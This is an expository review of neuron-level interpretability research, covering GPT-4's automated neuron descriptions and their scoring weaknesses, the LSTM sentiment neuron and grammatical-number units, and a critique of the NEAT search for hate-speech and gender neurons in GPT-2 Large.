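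The researchers wrote two tasks for each of six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, expressions of time, and plurals. About 80,000 of GPT-4's descriptions, or 27%, concerned one of these concepts. For each task, the researchers swapped the activations of a growing share of neurons. They added neurons in order of how well GPT-4's description scored, in order of how closely the neuron's activity followed the relevant words, or in random order.

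The neurons ranked by description did about as well as random ones on most tasks. They did better than random on numbers, but still far worse than neurons ranked by their activity. In the first layer, 80% of the causal effect came from the 20% of neurons whose activity followed the concept most closely, which is still hundreds of neurons. Changing a single neuron did not produce the expected answer in any task.

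A neuron can fail the single-neuron test even if its description is accurate. For example, "years" would perfectly describe a neuron that fired equally on every year, but replacing its activation on 2023 with its activation on 2000 would change nothing. Backup neurons could also hide a neuron's real contribution, as they can for facts. The comparison between rankings is stronger evidence against the descriptions, because the neurons ranked by activity did much better on the same tasks. Using GPT-4's descriptions to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing at random. The descriptions covered numbers and verbs, which should be easier to describe correctly than hate or fairness.

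### How a wrong description gets a high score

All 300 neurons in the observational test had a simulation score of at least 0.8, yet half of what made them fire didn't match their descriptions. This can happen because of how the scoring examples are chosen. Bills and colleagues calculated the score from ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random.

Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half of what it covers. The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the simulator guesses correctly on those. The mistake can only show up if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If a share p of all excerpts do, the probability of that is:

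1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p, for small p

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the mistake goes undetected 99.5% of the time and the description can get a perfect score.

The same arithmetic applies to socially loaded concepts. Suppose a neuron fires on a single slur and its description is "hateful language". Its top excerpts all contain the slur, so a simulator using that description will correctly predict high activations there. If one excerpt in a hundred contains some other kind of hateful language, there is only a 5% chance that any of the five random excerpts will show that the neuron doesn't fire on it. The score can also miss a description that is too narrow. If the neuron also fires on cookery, but less strongly, cookery won't appear among the top excerpts and is unlikely to appear among the random ones.

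Choi and colleagues use 20 top excerpts and five random ones, so their score has the same weakness. They included the random excerpts to penalise broad descriptions. If a description fits a fifth of all text, there is a 67% chance that it fits at least one of the five. But a description can be much too broad and still fit so little text that it probably fits none of them. Choi and colleagues also report that steering the model works better with precise descriptions, and they recommend a score that measures precision directly.

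Among Huang and colleagues' 300 neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so a higher score did not mean a more accurate description. All the scores were between 0.8 and 1, which makes any relationship harder to detect, and the correlation might well be positive across all neurons. But researchers who want trustworthy descriptions will choose among those with high scores, and in that range the score did not help identify the more accurate ones.

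Scoring methods that use less computation don't necessarily solve this. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which studies learned features instead of neurons, replaces the guessed activations with a yes-or-no judgement about whether a text would activate the feature. This saves a lot of computation, but the result still depends on the choice of texts.

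### What happens below the top activations

A description based on a neuron's strongest activations could be accurate about them and still miss most of what the neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much it misses in ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. They switched off one neuron at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of its error) changed on each of 50,000 images. They then calculated what share of the total change came from the images that activated the neuron most:

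TI(β) = (sum of |I(x)| over the top fraction β of images) / (sum of |I(x)| over all images)

I(x) is the neuron's impact on image x, averaged over the effects on accuracy and loss. If the neuron had the same impact on every image, TI(β) would equal β.

The top 15 images, the same number that one popular description method uses, accounted for 0.26% of a neuron's impact on average. The top 100 accounted for 1.5%, the top tenth of all images for 31%, and the top half for 77%. The strongest activations matter more than others, since those 15 images each had more than eight times the average impact, but there are very few of them.

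This measure somewhat undervalues neurons that detect rare concepts. Even if a neuron perfectly detected something that appears in one image in a thousand, its weak activations on the other 999 could easily have a larger total effect on the output. Those weak activations may not matter to someone interested in hate speech, but they sometimes have a meaning of their own. One ResNet-50 neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so the images that activated it most would not have shown the second response.

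Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted mix of concepts. The predicted activation on an image x is:

s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + … + wₙP(cₙ|x)

P(c|x) is the probability that concept c is present in the image, and each weight measures how strongly the neuron responds to that concept. Suppose the weights are 3 for snow and 1 for dogs. If a picture certainly shows a dog and no snow, the predicted activation is 1. The method estimates the probabilities from labels or with a model trained to match images with text, fits the weights on the full range of activations, and allows at most ten concepts per neuron.

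Oikarinen and Weng tested their descriptions, which each combine several concepts, on randomly selected images, without adding the images that activate each neuron most. For ResNet-50, the activations predicted from the descriptions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real ones, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. In a stricter test, they replaced each neuron's activation with the predicted one and measured how well this preserved the network's performance. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average activation. The descriptions scored 0.07, more than three times the previous best but still close to zero. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons have no short explanation.

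These results come from image models, and the share of impact below the top activations could differ in a language model. They are consistent with what Bills and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL, where most descriptions scored close to zero when the researchers used only random excerpts and replaced real activations with predicted ones. Applying the idea to fairness would also require a reliable estimate of P(unfair|x) for any text, which again means labelling a disputed concept. Oikarinen and Weng took their concepts mostly from object labels and a list of common English nouns.

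### Several descriptions for one neuron

Two papers from 2026 try to improve descriptions of neurons in language models by dropping the assumption that a neuron has one meaning. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) has GPT-4o write broad descriptions of a neuron's top excerpts, split them into single conditions, and group similar conditions. Each group counts as a separate meaning. GPT-4o then rewrites the description of each meaning up to five times, and a simulator picks the best of eight candidates in each round.

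They tried this on four layers each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Llama's neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 meanings, depending on the layer, while neurons in the other two models averaged 2.2 to 2.5. Rewriting raised the average simulation score by about 0.05 in Llama, to between 0.39 and 0.52, and by 0.06 to 0.10 in the other two models, to between 0.55 and 0.66.

NeuronScope's gains are measured against its own descriptions before rewriting, and repeatedly keeping the highest-scoring candidate should raise the score even if the descriptions hardly improve. Choi and colleagues found that selecting the best of 25 descriptions inflated their scores by about 0.04 on average, not much less than NeuronScope's gain in Llama. Liu and colleagues studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may not be typical. They compared their descriptions with those from Choi and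 colleagues' method only through examples.

Some of those examples cast doubt on the number of meanings NeuronScope finds. Choi and colleagues' method described one Llama neuron as responding to certain American towns, many of them with universities, including Rolla and Corvallis. NeuronScope gave the same neuron three meanings: the word "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions, and the names of any towns in the world. The first two fall within the third, so these are three guesses about how general the neuron is, and they can't all be right. Another neuron received six descriptions, nearly all of them about symbols and errors in computer code. Splitting by wording can therefore give several meanings to a neuron that has only one. For example, a neuron for hateful language could end up with separate meanings for insults, slurs and threats.

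Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tie concepts to intervals of activation. They report that even the neurons most closely associated with a concept also respond to others, but that each concept tends to produce activations of a characteristic size, in a roughly bell-shaped distribution that overlaps little with the rest. The 2025 version of *Neurons Speak in Ranges* defines a concept's range as:

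[μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

μ is the neuron's mean activation on examples of the concept, σ is the standard deviation, and the researcher chooses τ. If hateful passages gave a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, then with τ = 2 the range would run from 3 to 5. An experimenter who wants to remove hateful output would change the neuron only when its activation is within that range. (The formula applies to the entries of a layer's hidden-state vector, which are not necessarily feed-forward neurons in the sense used here.)

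Haider and colleagues report that this suppresses the target concept with much less damage to other concepts and to general performance than switching the neuron off. Some of that advantage is expected, because an intervention that applies less often usually does less damage. A fair comparison would use interventions that remove the same amount of the target concept. Also, even if the concepts in a dataset overlap little, an activation of 4 doesn't necessarily indicate hate. Where hateful text is rare, most passages in the range could still be harmless.

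### Are vague descriptions harder to refute?

More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons contain the phrase "related to". One is "mentions of pizza and related food items", and it is unclear whether that includes lasagne. Others name a broad category and then a narrower one, such as geographical locations, "particularly related to Shanghai". If that neuron does not activate on Paris, it is unclear whether the description is wrong. Huang and colleagues reasonably removed ambiguous sentences from their test, but this also removed some of the cases most likely to count against vague descriptions.

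Even so, the study seems to have refuted vaguer descriptions too. Neurons fired on 78% of the examples that fit a description of form, such as spelling, but on only 62% of the examples that fit other descriptions. This is the study's most direct evidence, but it is still indirect because the other descriptions include many concrete ones, such as colours. Neurons for spelling may also simply be more consistent.

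Descriptions that are too vague to predict anything can get very low simulation scores. Choi and colleagues show five candidate descriptions of a neuron that responds to the letters "ab" in fragments such as "stab" and "CAB". The description that listed such fragments scored 0.86, while two vague ones about technical terms scored 0.04 and 0.01. A description about stability and reliability scored 0.08. A reader who had seen only a few excerpts with the word "stable", which contains "ab", could have mistaken this neuron for one that represents an abstract idea.

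Descriptions between these extremes are the most likely to score well. "Hateful language" is specific enough for a simulator to find the right tokens in a neuron's top excerpts, and such language is rare enough that a few random excerpts will seldom contradict the description. A description can therefore be much too general without scoring any lower. This is often true of abstract and socially loaded labels, but also of some concrete ones, such as "European cities" for a neuron that fires only on Paris.

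Huang and colleagues' observational test would catch some of these errors, because it samples examples from the description. But it turns each description into a list of words and short phrases. For a description about appreciation, importance and overlooking, GPT-3.5 produced words such as "grateful", "crucial" and "neglect". For unfairness, GPT-3.5 would presumably list words like "biased" and "unjust", and a neuron that responded only to that vocabulary would pass the test.

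Feldhus and Kopf ask whether the language models that write the descriptions favour simple ones, such as the names of cities, and overlook abstract or relational ones. If they do, a neuron that responds to unfairness might be labelled "exams" or "courtrooms", and a search of the descriptions for "unfairness" would miss it. None of these studies directly compares the accuracy of abstract and concrete descriptions. To do so for unfairness, researchers would need sentences about rigged exams and biased judges that avoid obvious words such as "unfair". They would also need similar sentences that don't involve unfairness, such as one about a difficult exam that everyone sat under the same rules.

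## Has a single neuron been found for an abstract property?

Before transformers became standard, researchers reported single units for two abstract properties: whether a text is positive or negative, and whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They found both in recurrent networks, which read text in order and carry a memory from one step to the next. In an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, each hidden unit has a memory cell that can hold a number over many words. A transformer's feed-forward neuron has no such memory because it computes a new activation at every token. The recurrent units are therefore not neurons in the sense used so far, although the literature often calls them neurons.

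### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with one layer of 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network learned to predict the next byte of text, usually a single character, and received no labels for sentiment.

To find out what the model had learned, Radford and colleagues ran labelled reviews through it, recorded the value of every unit at the end of each review, and trained a simple classifier to predict the label from those values. The classifier needed surprisingly few labelled examples. With so few, it worked best with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs towards zero, which suggested that most units were irrelevant. When they inspected the weights, one unit stood out.

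The unit's final values on IMDB film reviews formed two clearly separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that the unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the network retained, and OpenAI wrote the same in its post announcing the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*.

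They also steered the network by fixing the unit at a positive or negative value while it generated text. The positive value produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and the negative value produced reviews containing phrases such as "a waste of time and money". The evidence consists of sample reviews, and the control was imperfect, since one negative sample begins "Great little item".

Radford and colleagues didn't know why a single unit had emerged, but they had two guesses. Sentiment affects so much of a review's wording that tracking it helps predict the text. And an LSTM's gates, which control what enters and leaves its memory, act on each unit separately, which may lead the network to represent a property in a single unit.

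### Informative but not necessary

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), Donnelly and Roegiest trained another network of the same kind and found a strongly predictive unit with positive and negative reversed, so the sentiment neuron was not an accident of one training run. They then used the original network to test how much a classifier depends on the sentiment neuron. The table gives the classifier's percentage accuracy on three sets of short reviews and on the full-length IMDB reviews.

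| Units the classifier could use | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment neuron never lowered the classifier's score by more than 0.66 percentage points. On IMDB, the dataset behind the original claim, the neuron alone scored within a point of the full set of neurons, but on each of the other datasets it scored about three points lower than the full set.

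Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford data, each with 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron. But this compares 100 units with one, and many weak signals can combine into a strong one, as they did with Huang and colleagues' random neurons. If 101 units were each right 57% of the time, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 92% of the time. Real units make overlapping errors, so the gain would be smaller.

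The two papers are compatible because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs, not from the language model. The neuron was still active while the model processed each review, and could influence the other units at every step. Their result shows that other units also contain information about sentiment, which contradicts OpenAI's claim if the claim means that they contain very little. It doesn't show what the language model would do without the neuron. Neither paper reports the experiment that would test this, which is to set the neuron to zero inside the model and check whether the model can still continue a positive review appropriately.

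A neuron can be informative and able to steer the output without being necessary, because other units may do the same job.

Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the network's final state depends heavily on how a review ends. When they added the word "Wonderful" to every test example in the Stanford data, accuracy fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance. Averaging the units over the whole review raised accuracy on the altered examples to 89.13%. The test used all the units, so it doesn't isolate the sentiment neuron, but Radford and colleagues had described that neuron as an estimate of local sentiment. A unit can therefore track the tone of the current passage without representing the reviewer's overall verdict.

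### Sentiment as a direction in transformers

Researchers studying transformers have looked for sentiment mainly along directions in the residual stream. A single neuron is a special case of a direction, with all the weight on one dimension, so *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024) treats the sentiment neuron as an early example of the same kind of representation.

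They wrote short film reviews from a template, some with positive adjectives and others with negative ones, and recorded the residual stream vector at each adjective. One of their methods sorts these vectors into two clusters and takes the line between the centres as the sentiment direction. Using only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, this method found a direction that also separated positive from negative words in ordinary web text.

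This direction reflected context as well as individual words. In GPT-2 small, words such as "doubt" started out negative along it, but after "don't" they usually became positive in later layers. Tigges and colleagues found that the sign flipped in 96% of the 27 negated examples they tested.

To test whether a sentiment direction was responsible for the model's classifications, they removed the component along it at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8B, an openly available model. They used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. It fell to 62% on short reviews and 57% on IMDB, where guessing would score 50%. Removing random directions from the short reviews changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. When they removed the sentiment component only at commas, accuracy fell to 82%. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have been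 using commas to store the sentiment of the text before them.

Tigges and colleagues also swapped the sentiment component between paired positive and negative phrases, and the result depended on how they had found the sentiment direction. In a smaller Pythia model, the swap reversed the answer 53.5% of the time with a direction optimised to change the model's answers on the template reviews, but only 14.8% of the time with the direction from clustering. The two directions were closely aligned in the larger model, but a direction that tracks sentiment well isn't necessarily the best one for controlling it.

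These results don't rule out a sentiment neuron in a transformer, because Tigges and colleagues focused on attention and hardly examined feed-forward neurons. Later work has continued to study directions. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) steers and ablates directions for sentiment and specific emotions in Qwen models.

### Units that carry grammatical number

Grammatical number is a cleaner test because everyone agrees on the right answer. In "the boy near the cars greets", the verb must agree with "boy", although "cars" is closer. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied how a recurrent network with 1,300 hidden units, trained on Wikipedia, handles this agreement. They set each unit to zero in turn and checked how often the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the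 wrong one.

Two units stood out, one for singular and one for plural subjects. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and a dash marks a drop of less than 10%.

| Example | Full network | Singular unit off | Plural unit off |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | – | 78.3 |
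| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | 54.0 | – |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | – | 63.7 |

Only removing the singular unit or the plural unit consistently reduced the network's accuracy on the hard sentences to roughly chance. This is unusually strong evidence that these units are responsible for the network's performance on those sentences. Removing either unit did little harm to accuracy on sentences with the other kind of subject. On a collection of real sentences, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit had no comparable effect.

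Lakretz and colleagues could also explain how the units work. An LSTM updates each memory cell with the rule:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜnₜ

Here cₜ₋₁ is the old memory, nₜ is a new value computed at the current word, and the gates fₜ and iₜ are numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the singular unit stores −1 at "boy". If fₜ is 1 and iₜ is 0 when the network reads "cars", the memory stays at −1 whatever the new value is. If both gates were 0.5 and the new value were +1, the memory would become 0 and the unit would no longer record that the subject is singular. A third unit, which the researchers call a syntax unit, stays active from the subject to the verb. Its connections to both number units push fₜ towards 1 and iₜ towards 0, which preserves their memory until the verb.

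When the verb was close to the subject, removing any single unit made little difference. A more distributed group of units also encoded number, including ten that tracked the most recent noun. Removing those ten together hurt performance on these easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten. In "the boy near the cars", the ten units switch to plural at "cars", so they don't help with the verb. Lakretz and colleagues suspect that these units cause some of the network's mistakes, because the two long-range units almost always encode the correct number even when the network answers incorrectly.

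This division may help explain why Niu and colleagues could suppress BERT's plural neuron without changing most of the model's choices. Their sentences put "these" or "those" right next to the noun, and single units in the LSTM mattered least over short distances. BERT and the LSTM are very different, though, so this is only a possible explanation.

*Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models* (Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina, 2025) extended the approach to French gender, which speakers generally can't infer from a noun's meaning. Each of the eight networks had between one and five critical units, and removing one could lower accuracy by more than 40% in some sentences with a distracting noun. Removing these units harmed agreement with feminine nouns far more than with masculine ones. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that the networks treat masculine as the default and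 store it more diffusely.

### Number in transformers

A transformer doesn't need a unit to hold the subject's number until the verb, because attention can retrieve it from the subject's position. However, in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found that 18 of the roughly 131,000 feed-forward neurons in Pythia-1B, together with one attention head, captured the main channel for number agreement. The circuit worked on other sentence structures and on real sentences from Wikipedia.

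One of their tests replaces a group's activations on "The key to the cabinet" with its activations on "The keys to the cabinet". They measure how far this moves the prediction from "is" towards "are":

sufficiency = (G₁ − Gₛ) / (G₁ − G₂)

G is the average of log(P(is)/P(are)). Its value is G₁ for "key", G₂ for "keys" and Gₛ after the swap. If G₁ is 3, G₂ is −3 and Gₛ is 0, the group accounts for half of the difference. This standard of sufficiency is less strict than the one Barez and colleagues require, because the rest of the model keeps running normally.

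Pythia-1B learned agreement within the first 2% of training, using a diffuse set of neurons. The circuit became more compact later, although accuracy didn't improve. A network can evidently handle an abstract property without dedicated neurons and develop them afterwards.

The neurons may not be specific to number either. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tests the claim in its title by ablating the top 1% of units for each grammatical phenomenon in seven models. Number can also be controlled without choosing neurons. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) intervenes along a single direction to reverse agreement, and studies six transformers with up to 32 billion parameters.

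Calling number a binary property needs some qualification. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few learned features. Removing plural features from a plural subject made a small Pythia model produce singular verbs, while removing the corresponding singular features had less effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the absence of that mark, and they report similar results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

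### Why hate is a harder case

Grammatical number and French gender are both abstract, yet in recurrent networks a few units were critical to each, so abstractness alone doesn't rule out a dedicated unit. But English number has only two values, so one memory cell can store which one applies. A singular subject also makes "greets" more likely than "greet" whatever the sentence is about, so a unit with a constant effect on verb forms is useful in many kinds of text.

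Hate comes in degrees, people disagree about where it begins, and it doesn't determine what text comes next. A hateful comment might precede another insult, an angry reply or a moderator's warning. A neuron that always promoted the same words after hateful text would often make the network's predictions worse.

Sentiment falls between the two. It also comes in degrees, but the successful tests reduced it to positive and negative. Radford and colleagues' full network scored a record 91.8% on the two-way version of the Stanford data, but its 52.9% on the five-way version was slightly below the best earlier result. The network was also trained only on reviews, where sentiment is unusually useful for prediction. Hate is rarely as central to ordinary text as sentiment is to reviews, though a network trained mainly on abusive forum posts might be more likely to develop a unit for it.

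Grammatical number is also much easier to test. When Lakretz and colleagues switched off the plural unit, the network began to prefer verb forms that were plainly wrong. If someone switches off a supposed hate neuron, there is no equivalent error to count.

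## What did the search for hate-speech and gender neurons show?

In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) searched for hate-speech and gender neurons in GPT-2 Large, which has 184,320 feed-forward neurons (36 layers of 5,120). They tested the supposed hate neurons by removing them and measuring how well the model could still predict the last word of a hateful sentence. They present their method as a way to study neuron-level responsibility for "broader and human-like concepts". Some of the reported effects are very large, but the hate and gender results differ a lot in how much they support that claim.

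### How NEAT selects neurons

The method starts from 2,000 sentences that express the concept. Kavuri and colleagues run each sentence through the model, average the last layer's vectors over the sentence's tokens, and then average over the sentences:

c = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

Here rᵢ is the average vector of sentence i, and N is 2,000. They call c the concept vector and feed it back into the model as if it were the embedding of a single token, the vector that the residual stream starts with.

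They also choose a list of words to stand for the concept. They then remove one neuron at a time, by setting its output vector to zero, and record how the probabilities of the listed words change. The neuron's score is:

E = Σ |log p′(t) − log p(t)|

The sum runs over the listed words. p(t) is the probability of word t with the neuron in place, and p′(t) is its probability without the neuron. The neurons with the highest scores become the "concept neurons".

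The vertical bars mean that the direction of the change doesn't matter. If removing a neuron doubles the probability of a slur from 0.001 to 0.002, that word adds 0.69 to the score, and it adds the same amount if the probability halves to 0.0005. So a neuron that makes slurs less likely can score as highly as one that makes them more likely. The hate score also has no term for unrelated words, so a neuron whose removal changes probabilities across the entire vocabulary will rank highly because the listed words change too.

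Kavuri and colleagues get the probabilities by converting the output of the neuron's own layer directly into a prediction, as if it were the last layer. This takes little compute, but it ignores what the later layers would have done with the neuron's output. A neuron in an early layer may have a small direct effect and a large indirect one, or the reverse.

### What the averaging saves and what it loses

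NEAT's main practical advantage is its speed. Testing every neuron on every sentence would take 184,320 × 2,000, or about 369 million, forward passes (runs of an input through the model). NEAT tests every neuron on one vector, so it needs 184,320 passes plus the 2,000 that build the vector. In general, this reduces the number of passes from n × m to roughly n, for n neurons and m examples.

This saving can make the results less accurate because neurons are not linear, so a neuron's response to the average input can differ from its average response to the separate inputs. As a simplified example, suppose a ReLU neuron's input is +3 on half of the hateful sentences and −3 on the other half. Its activation is 3 on the first half and 0 on the second, which averages 1.5. But the average input is 0, which gives an activation of 0, so NEAT would miss the neuron. The risk is greater for a broad concept,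 because insults about religion and insults about disability may push the same neuron in opposite directions.

The average, c, also includes much that is unrelated to hate, such as the English grammar, common words and informal style that hateful Wikipedia comments share with harmless ones. When Tigges and colleagues looked for sentiment, they took the line between the centres of positive and negative examples, which cancels whatever the two groups have in common. Kavuri and colleagues don't subtract anything from their average, so it is unclear how much of their hate vector is about hate. They also use the vector as an input, which is odd because last-layer vectors are suited to predicting the next token, while the first layer normally receives a vector for the current one.

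NEAT may still pick the right neurons, since even a crude search can find good candidates if the later tests are strict enough.

### Ten neurons and the last word of a hateful comment

In the hate experiment, Kavuri and colleagues removed the ten highest-scoring neurons together, then measured the model's probability for the true last token of each of ten hateful sentences. They compared NEAT with seven other ways to choose ten neurons, four of which appear below. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the true token is the model's top prediction, 1/2 if it is the second, and so on.

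| How the ten neurons were chosen | Average probability of the true token | Average log-probability | Average reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEAT | 5.28 × 10⁻⁶ | −12.2 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Effect on the top guess for one sentence | 0.100 | −10.9 | 0.102 |
| Size of activation | 0.007 | −5.2 | 0.180 |
| Activation × length of output vector | 0.396 | −1.1 | 0.95 |
| Length of output vector | 0.987 | −0.01 | 1.0 |

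Kavuri and colleagues treat lower numbers as better, on the grounds that a bigger disruption shows a stronger link to hate. But damage of any kind can lower the numbers. The ten neurons most important to GPT-2 Large for every sort of text could easily get the lowest numbers in the comparison.

The size of the drop fits well with general damage to the model. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a uniform guess gives each one a probability of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵. After NEAT's removals, the true token's probability averages about a quarter of that and is below the uniform level in all ten sentences. A model that had lost only its representation of hate should still be able to predict which kinds of words can end an English sentence, and that alone would usually keep the true token's probability well above the uniform level.

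This isn't conclusive. A working model gives most words a probability below 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ in most contexts, because it concentrates its probability on a few good candidates. If the ten sentences all ended in slurs, and the edited model had simply stopped predicting slurs, the probabilities could look the same. The ranks are also inconclusive. The true token ranked between about 10,600th and 19,000th, which is far too low for a working prediction but a little better than a random ordering would usually place it.

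Kavuri and colleagues don't report running the edited model on sentences without hate, which would be the obvious way to decide. Their appendix contains only a clustering experiment on gender. They say they measured the unedited model first, but they don't give its score.

The last row of the table gives a good idea of that score. Removing the neurons with the longest output vectors left the true token with an average probability of 0.987, so the intact model presumably gave every true ending a probability close to 1. Probabilities this high are very unusual for ordinary sentences. Perhaps the comments repeat one insult, as abusive posts sometimes do, or "top 10" means the ten sentences the model predicted best. The paper doesn't explain the ranking or print the sentences, which Kavuri and colleagues withheld as offensive and plan to release separately. If the comments are repetitive, the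 test mostly measures whether the model can continue a repetition, and a neuron that supports copying would look like a hate neuron.

Kavuri and colleagues also argue that their neurons generalise across sentences while neurons found from one sentence do not. The second row of the table gives this some support, but less than the gap between 0.100 and 5.28 × 10⁻⁶ suggests. An average probability of 0.100 with an average log-probability of −10.9 would result if the neurons found from one sentence left one prediction in ten intact and damaged the other nine about as badly as NEAT did. In one case, neurons chosen from one comment cut the probability of another comment's last token to 5.45 × 10⁻⁷, which is lower than the 3.92 × 10⁻⁶ that NEAT reached.

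The ten test sentences came from the same sample of 2,000 that produced the concept vector, but this matters less than it might because each sentence contributes only one two-thousandth of the average. The bigger limitation is that all the sentences came from one corpus, which isn't really about hate. Kavuri and colleagues call it "Wiki Hate", but the work they cite for it is *Ex Machina*, and Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) assembled the corpus to study personal attacks on Wikipedia. Even a flawless result would therefore have concerned insults, such as calling another editor an idiot, which isn't hate speech in the usual sense. A sweeping claim about immigrants may be hate speech even if it attacks no one in particular.

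### A few neurons can disable a whole model

Ten neurons out of 184,320 could plausibly ruin a model's predictions in general, because masking a few neurons has done so in much larger models. In one example from *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), masking three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct turned correct answers to questions such as "What is the capital of France?" into garbled characters.

Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, showed that a search for a social concept can return neurons that unrelated tasks depend on. They ranked neurons in Llama-7B by their importance for gender bias, averaged over 1,000 sentences, and two neurons from an early layer came in the top ten. Masking just those two reduced accuracy from 63.5% to 31.5% on a reading test and from 51.9% to 7.5% on arithmetic. Yu and Ananiadou call them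 "general neurons" and observe that using more examples did not remove them from the ranking.

The general neurons fire at the start token, a marker that opens every text in Llama. This could be a particular problem for NEAT, because its concept vector is the model's entire input and so occupies the first position. If GPT-2 Large has similar neurons that respond to the first position regardless of the input there, the hate search would probably pick them up. Kavuri and colleagues don't list the layers of their ten neurons, which would have been a useful clue to whether this happened.

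### Removing the neurons for "he" and "she"

The gender experiment is much better designed, because its score includes a contrast. Kavuri and colleagues used the dataset that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, built from 397,340 online biographies. They sorted the professions by hand into stereotypically male and stereotypically female ones, and made a concept vector from 2,000 sentences of each kind. They also drew up one list of masculine words, including "he", "father" and "king", and a matching feminine list. The score for a male neuron is:

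E(male) = Σ |change in log p, masculine words| − Σ |change in log p, feminine words|

The score for a female neuron reverses the two terms. If each list has three words, a neuron that shifts all six by 0.5 scores zero, whereas one that shifts the masculine words by 0.5 and the feminine words by 0.1 has a male score of 1.2. The subtraction filters out neurons that affect all the words equally, a control the hate score lacks.

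To test the neurons, they gave the model a biography and separately added up the probabilities of masculine and feminine next tokens. The larger total counted as the model's guess about the person's gender. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses.

| Neurons removed | Male neurons off: men | Male neurons off: women | Female neurons off: men | Female neurons off: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
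| 0 | 98.4 | 95.1 | 98.4 | 95.1 |
| 1 | 69.2 | 98.6 | 97.6 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 99.1 | 96.2 | 4.3 |
| 11 | 5.0 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 2.9 |

These are strong results. Removing a single neuron lowered accuracy on women from 95.1% to 13.9% and accuracy on men by less than one point. The effect went in the predicted direction for both sets of neurons, which general damage to the model would produce only by luck. The sample also seems to be larger than the paper states. Kavuri and colleagues mention 400 biographies, but some of their accuracies differ by only 0.02 points. With 400 biographies, one biography would change an accuracy by at least 0.25 points. A difference of 0.02 points requires at least 5,000 biographies of one gender.

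The neurons' function is less clear. With 11 male neurons removed, the model calls nearly everyone a woman, which is why its accuracy on women rises to 99.2%. Its average accuracy across the two genders is 52%, about what it would score by ignoring the biography. The removal may have erased the model's information about gender, or it may just have made masculine words less likely everywhere. Suppose masculine words have a total probability of 0.10 after a man's biography and feminine words have 0.06. Halving the masculine total to 0.05 flips the guess, even if the model still distinguishes men from women perfectly. Comparing the ratio of the two totals between men's and women's biographies would show whether the model still distinguishes them.

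Removing the female neurons also lowered accuracy on men from 98.4% to 96.5%. This is a small sign that the removal did more than make feminine words less likely relative to masculine ones, since that change alone could not have lowered accuracy on men.

The test may not involve stereotypes. De-Arteaga and colleagues determined each person's gender from the pronouns in the biography, so a model can get nearly every answer right by repeating a "he" or "she" it has just read. Kavuri and colleagues come close to accepting this in their appendix, where they describe the neurons as linking gender with the gendered pronouns in the dataset, rather than merely storing bias.

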